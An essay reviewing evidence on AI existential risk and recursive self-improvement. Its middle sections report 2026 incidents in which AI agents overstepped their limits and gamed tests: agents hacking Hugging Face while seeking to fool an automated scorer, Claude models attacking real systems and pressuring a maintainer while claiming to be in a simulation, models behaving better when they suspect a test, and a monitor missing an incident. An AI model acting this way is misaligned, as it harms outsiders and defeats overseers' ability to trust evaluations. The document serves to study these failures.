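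Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the dispute about rogue AI has distracted people from a simpler danger. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence that did exactly what its users asked would still make it far easier to invent something catastrophic, such as an engineered virus. Developers can train their own models to refuse such requests, but they can't make everyone else do the same, and others can remove the safeguards. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain a publicly available model to give much more help with making pandemic agents.

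## What current AI systems show about the default

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can check directly whether ordinary training would give one goals its developers did not intend. Weaker systems offer some evidence. In 2026, several AI models broke into strangers' computers while developers or government testers were measuring how well the models could hack. Investigators have since reviewed the records and replayed parts of them.

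The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks by themselves using ordinary software tools. An agent usually writes out its reasoning as it works. This text, called the chain of thought, is the main evidence of why a model acted as it did, although it can be incomplete or misleading.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software. An agent passes by retrieving a secret string. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to break into through the specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but some with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages in a shared system for downloading software. About 1,200 agents used the system this way, and about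 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own programs on its servers and gained access to private records.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the flags they had calculated.

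The incident counts as misalignment because the agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and they often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it judged that this would manipulate a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

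Some of this behavior fits the theory of instrumental goals rather well. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked, and 66 also had a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them but hoped to find something useful there. Other behavior fits less well. Agents repeatedly ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments that might help the others, which a system that cared only about its own score would not do. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances. That training might explain the behavior, but the investigation did not examine how the behavior arose in training.

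The agents also engaged in limited deception. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked outputs, all apparently small tests of a technique for fooling the scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people. These findings are less certain than they would be for a simpler incident, because the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. About 5 percent of the agents were copies of the same model, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. The rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

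### Claude on the real internet

OpenAI's agents wrote openly that they were exceeding their instructions, but in four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, its Claude models had reasons to think they weren't exceeding theirs. In each incident, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. The testers told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

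In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public repository that programmers use to install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but the model used credentials leaked by one of these systems to get into a real company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation.

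Anthropic at first took such statements more or less at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it changed its view after further experiments. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the copies were answering a direct question and the original often wasn't considering the matter at all. But the original attributed 72 percent of the evidence to the simulation, so it was not just failing to mention that the evidence was real.

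Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a readiness to continue a task even when doing so might cause harm. In another experiment, researchers replayed moments close to a harmful action and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more steps since reading it, and never when there was no reminder.

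Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that it had found a real company, whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target, and assumed that the company had agreed to take part. It downloaded user data and deleted an account. In replays, adding more evidence that the company was real made no difference. Adding a notice that denied access cut the share of runs in which the model did anything to the company's site from 69 to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have respected the limits it noticed, but it rarely checked for them.

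The other two cases include some behavior that doesn't look like relentless pursuit of a goal. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up on a task it had accidentally made impossible, but a fault in the test setup kept it from leaving. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name. That was partly luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of replays from the same point. But when researchers changed its instructions to let it quit without penalty, it always quit soon after its original target went down.

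Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence. It also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the testers had cut off internet access as intended, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on controls outside the AI. But those controls can also fail. One monitor that Anthropic tested on the records checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as evidence that nobody was getting hurt.

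### Saying one thing and doing another

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 that July, during an exercise in which it had deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

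Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run where it was allowed to continue. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

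Six of the seven models in this experiment, including some from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they would answer that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. A model can therefore give the right answer in conversation and act against it in the middle of a long task, which makes answers to moral questions, such as the refusal Thorstad got from GPT-4o, less reassuring.

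Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' justifications and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. One was to infer from a file of instructions for an AI assistant that the maintainer must be an AI too. All the invalid arguments they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete its tasks, though they call their evidence for that cause indirect.

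### Learning what the grader wants

None of these investigations established how training had led to the behavior. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, comes closer to doing so. It examines reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automated, scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as both lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell which one a model has learned by watching it.

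In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set what the grader rewards against what the developer prefers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, which was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then got a job that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

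| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies of each version differed only in what they had read, so the difference in their behavior measures how much beliefs about the grader controlled it. That difference grew almost fivefold between the two stages. In a set of 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between two parties that were not graders changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later version had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

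This is some of the most direct evidence so far that training selects for behavior and that the motive behind the behavior can still be wrong. It also partly supports Belrose and Pope's objection to treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all the goals it might have had. The o3 versions learned to follow something very close to what the training had rewarded, rather than an arbitrary aim.

The evidence comes mainly from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied from test to test. A released model would also have had safety training, which might remove much of the tendency. Højmark and colleagues argue that it might not, because a model that correctly guesses what its graders will reward gets full marks, which leaves the training nothing to correct. But they did not test how much of the tendency survives. Their method also can't distinguish a model that seeks high scores for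 their own sake from one that seeks them for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Only a model with a further purpose would be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense.

Rewarding a model for cheating makes the problem worse. When Højmark and colleagues tested an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. Anthropic found something similar when it simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had learned to cheat in training did so in 38 percent of runs. If flawed training tasks are a large part of the cause, developers can address it by finding and removing those tasks.

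### Signs of improvement

Anthropic says it has been removing such tasks, and its newer models behave better than Mythos 5. The table combines results from two of Anthropic's simulated tests with results from a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues used. It lists the models roughly from oldest to newest, and a dash means the source gives no figure.

| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to get out of its restricted environment (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
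|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |

Escape attempts fell sharply over these generations, apart from the jump with Mythos 5. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in the hacking exercise more often than Opus 4.6 had. The absolute rates are probably overestimates, because another AI was running that exercise and trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of the training. People who expect ordinary methods to be enough would predict this kind of progress, and it came from fairly ordinary work.

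However, models can get low scores for very different reasons. In the scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave was practical difficulty. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is a much better reason if it is the real one.

### Models that suspect a test

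Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the later Claude models' lower attack rates to better alignment, because models that suspect a test of their alignment generally don't attack. In only 2 percent of the scenarios did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was in such a test. The later Claude models did so far more often.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its test results could greatly understate how often it would attack in real use. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model suspects a test in 95 percent of test runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 20 percent of the rest. Its measured attack rate is 1 percent, the same as for a model that never suspects a test and attacks in 1 percent of all runs. In real use, where there are fewer signs of a test, the first model might attack up to 20 times as often as the second. Nobody knows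 the true numbers for any current model.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. In every run of Anthropic's hacking exercise that included a severely harmful action, the model treated something as fake, and it was right, since the exercise was a simulation. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, but in 89 percent of runs it also wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. The researchers still advise treating such behavior as important evidence, because Mythos 5 said much the same about real people.

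More realistic tests would help with both problems, but more capable models are likely to get better at recognizing them. If testers don't know what a model believes about its situation, they can't easily judge how far to trust its good behavior.

### What researchers expect

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts carried out the largest well-known survey of how people in the field see the overall risk, and 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. Different groups of respondents got differently worded questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

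| What would cause it | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Yet about two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

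The answers are not very consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, but the group asked about it gave a median twice as high as the group asked about AI advances in general. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects. The survey is therefore poor evidence of the actual probability, though it is good evidence that serious concern was common among AI researchers in 2023 and that most of them were far from MIRI's near-certainty. It also came before any of the incidents described here.

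### From these systems to a superintelligence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could be stopped. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on July 12, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Their goal, a passing score on a test, was also quite limited. MIRI's argument depends on a system having a goal that outlasts its task and is worth taking control from people to achieve. The closest thing in the records is that OpenAI's agents wanted to make their "collective" more capable, which nobody had asked for, but they wanted this mostly so they could find better ways to cheat.

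The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models break more rules. In the scenarios of Järviniemi and colleagues, the attack rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0 percent with GPT-5.5 to 7 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent with GPT-6 Astra, while the rate for Anthropic's models rose with Mythos 5 and then fell. Højmark and colleagues worry that a model that follows its grader may have no reason to follow its developers' wishes when no grader is present. In the extreme case, they say, such a model might try to seize control of the grading, though the o3 versions had no realistic opportunity to do so.

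The evidence bears more directly on Carlsmith's hope that AI systems of intermediate ability will reliably refuse to do certain things, whatever else they want. Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a limit it had just read but often ignored it three steps later. This doesn't refute Carlsmith, because a reminder inserted into a task is weaker than an aversion built up by training. But it does mean developers can't assume that a model that behaves well in short exchanges will keep refusing through days of work on a frustrating problem.

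People noticed some of these failures quickly. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team spotted unusual data transfers leaving its systems during the evaluation. Anthropic, however, found its four incidents only by searching about 481 million old transcripts, and one incident from January 2026 went unnoticed until August. Even that was soon enough, because the models had done limited damage and were still under their developers' control. Survivable failures, however many there are, can't directly test MIRI's fear of one that nobody survives. But these failures do show how long it can take to notice that a model has misbehaved, and developers will have less time to notice if each generation of AI helps to build the next one faster.

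## Whether AI could improve itself faster than people can respond

People use "singularity" for a future in which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can follow or steer what happens. The idea assumes that AI can do AI research, that each gain speeds up the next, and that one project thereby gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. The earlier assumptions can hold without the later ones. If AI does the research but every improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress may jump once and then slow down. If the gains do accelerate, several rival projects might accelerate together.

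### From Good to Chalmers

The British statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply that an explosion may not follow. The difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them, or the work might have to wait for something that intelligence alone can't supply.

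In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out how AI could become far more intelligent than any person. In his argument, people build AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI leads to a more intelligent one, and the improvement repeats. The repetition depends on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its makers can design one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the process can go on for a long time. Chalmers added that "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines, could prevent this.

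These premises imply that the gains continue, but not that they speed up. Chalmers treats speed separately, using an argument he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Once AI running on those computers takes over the engineering, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Counting the last two-year doubling, the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. The argument assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of thought, which is very optimistic.

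### A simple model

A small change to Solomonoff's argument allows for improvements that get harder to find. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be all the research anyone has done on it so far. In suitable units,

A = R^r.

The exponent r is the number of times the software (A) doubles each time total research (R) doubles. If AI does all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to A.

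To double A, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI doing it works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
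|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 256 years | about 500 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. An intelligence explosion happens if r is above 1, while progress gradually slows if r is below 1. But values of 1.2 and 0.8 both give enormous improvement within about a decade, so the difference between them is much less dramatic than it sounds.

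In reality r would not stay constant. If r stayed at 2, the software would double infinitely many times in less than 21 months, which is impossible. Researchers tend to use up the easier ideas first, and a task must require some minimum amount of computation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

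The model also assumes that AI does all the research and that its output rises exactly in line with A. Neither is true today.

### Estimates of r and the limits on research

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use this to make a rough estimate of r. The computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling to about a third of its previous value each year, and AI companies' staff and computing power have also grown about threefold a year. That makes r about 1, which is on the boundary.

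The estimate could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues collect other studies, whose estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, depending on the scale of the models and the parts of training they cover. With the same growth in research effort, r would be between about 0.4 and 2.1.

Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, lean towards a higher value of r. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model also includes limits on how far software can improve and diminishing returns from running many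 AI researchers at once. They guess that full automation of AI research would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Progress at these rates would be very fast, but far slower than the near-instant jump that people often imagine.

The need for experiments may be the tightest limit on how fast AI could improve itself. Developers find out whether an idea works by training models with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest went to experiments. If the number of chips is fixed and every idea needs testing, thinking faster may mostly add to the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Training a model from scratch also takes months.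 Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both problems, and better software does allow more experiments on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, and they describe it as inconclusive.

Adding more AI researchers doesn't necessarily speed up research in proportion to their numbers, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. According to an Epoch AI report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over AI research.

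Partial automation has a similar problem. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient but can't improve the other. The total cost falls only to 55 percent of the original, and would still be 50 percent if the improved process became free. A shortage of good data could limit the savings in the same way.

Developers can ease some of these limits by buying more chips, but that takes money, factories and electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs, probably within a decade.

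### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, who doubts that AI would seek power to a catastrophic degree, also disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have given, and that we can't simply assume Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

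One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Over that period the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. The method that gives an r of about 1 for AI software therefore gives about 5 for chips. An explosion is possible even when ideas get much harder to find, provided the technology being improved also does the research.

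But Thorstad's case is stronger when it comes to turning more transistors into more intelligence. In chess and several other fields, steady improvements in performance have required exponential growth in computing power. If research ability behaves the same way, doubling A might not come close to doubling the AI's research output. To include this in the simple model, let s be the percentage by which research output rises when A rises by 1 percent. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the one before, and an explosion requires r × s to be greater than 1. Both Solomonoff's analysis and the simple model use s = 1.

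Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. Davidson and Houlden accept these limits and argue for a large but temporary acceleration. Much of Thorstad's criticism doesn't apply to them because he is attacking a bolder claim, but their claim still depends on values of r and s that nobody has measured well. The best reply to him would be direct evidence of how much research AI can do and how much that speeds up the work.

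### How much AI research AI can do

AI companies have published considerable evidence that AI can do much of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. As a standard test, the company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

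Choosing what to work on is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour and asked models what they would have done next. In 64 percent of these cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice. But it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, so the 64 percent is partly a result of selecting moments when people had done badly.

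OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of their own. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

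Companies have an interest in making their products look capable, so an outside test is useful. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and gave each model 40 hours on one AI chip per attempt. The model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard. A model that reaches the same score with half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2.

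Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert. The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Models now reach good answers much sooner, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

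None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the result doesn't show that AI can't have original ideas. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention. The problems were unusually well defined. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The best human experts were also better than the models at telling a real improvement from random variation.

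These results strongly support the assumption that AI can do AI research, at least when someone else has chosen the problem and the answer is easy to check. They don't yet show that AI can do every part of that research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60 percent chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

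### Whether each gain speeds up the next

If AI doubles researchers' productivity once and then stops improving it, progress will be faster but won't keep accelerating. An intelligence explosion would appear in the data as a rate of progress that keeps rising for reasons other than extra staff and chips.

The best available measurement comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR could produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) only because Anthropic let its staff see internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though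 METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

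This is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but weaker evidence that each gain speeds up the next, because a one-time jump in productivity would look much the same at first. Epoch AI found that scores on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, had already started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models that reason before they answer. Claude was writing hardly any of Anthropic's code then, so a large acceleration can happen without much help from AI.

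Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks METR's findings suggest that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Most of the disagreement is about whether the acceleration will compound.

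Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate this from AI's effect on researchers' productivity. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index and calculate that the feedback sustains itself only if a one-point gain raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a rise of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. In the simple model, this makes s about 0.6. With r at 1, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before if staff and computing power stayed fixed. By this estimate, there is no intelligence explosion yet, although the figure has been rising.

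Their calculation left out research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn added the improvement in taste they had measured, the feedback in a fully automated laboratory sustained itself across most of the range Cunningham and colleagues thought plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the feedback sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. They also put their result into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The chance that better taste alone would cause an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations because the results depend on the recent trend continuing and carrying over from small experiments to the largest ones.

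Some evidence suggests smaller effects. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) started a new experiment but judged its results unreliable, largely because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. METR thinks these refusals probably made the benefit look smaller than it was, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026.

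Still, the old result is a good reason to distrust what people say about their own productivity. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough.

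Epoch AI also found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility of an explosion confined to such abilities. AI could then keep getting better at making training more efficient without improving as quickly at persuasion, strategy or running a factory. Such an explosion would be less dangerous in some ways, but hacking and much of the work of building more AI depend on programming and mathematics.

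### Whether one project would gain a decisive lead

In the simple model, whether faster improvement turns a small lead into a large one depends on r. Suppose two projects each take six months to complete their first doubling, and one starts three months after the other. If r is 1, the leader's software stays about 1.4 times as good as the follower's. If r is 0.5, the proportional gap shrinks almost to nothing. If r is 2, when the leader has completed ten doublings, the follower has completed only five, so the leader's software is 32 times as good.

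In this example, neither project learns from the other. Real companies publish some of their research, hire each other's staff and study each other's products, and a spy might steal a model. Developers also have different amounts of computing power, so a follower with more chips could overtake the leader. Willison (2026) quotes a statement, apparently Anthropic's, that its discoveries about how to get more out of its chips build on each other and give it an advantage that is "hard to replicate". In the statement, the company also expects Claude to make such discoveries by itself. If Claude does, the advantage could grow, though this is a company's account of its own prospects.

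There is little other evidence for a decisive lead. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build AI, and that this is starting to happen across the industry. Amodei runs Anthropic and wants developers to slow down. If several companies are speeding up together, they may keep each other in check, but people could still lose control of all their systems. A lead in software also does not by itself give anyone a lead in weapons, money or political control.

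### How much time people would have

People could run out of time to respond even without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI could do is growing about 25-fold a year, because computing power is increasing and each unit of it supports more AI work. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. They argue that once AI can do as much research as all human researchers combined, it could soon drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. For this to happen, AI must be able to do most kinds of research and existing trends must continue for some years, but each gain doesn't have to come faster than the last.

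Human institutions would not speed up to match AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the government would have taken a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. Officials might have AI advisers, but they would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

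AI could speed up safety research as well. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

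Much safety research is hard to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while other people agreed with them an estimated 77 percent of the time. If AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, it may speed up work on new capabilities more than work on making them safe. OpenAI says that it can't assume safety work will keep pace, and that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to fully automated self-improvement.

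Problems also take time to notice, about seven months in the case of Anthropic's January 2026 incident. If METR's central estimate is right, the company's models now improve as much on tasks with clear answers in seven months as they used to in fourteen.

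## Which kind of dangerous technology advanced AI would be

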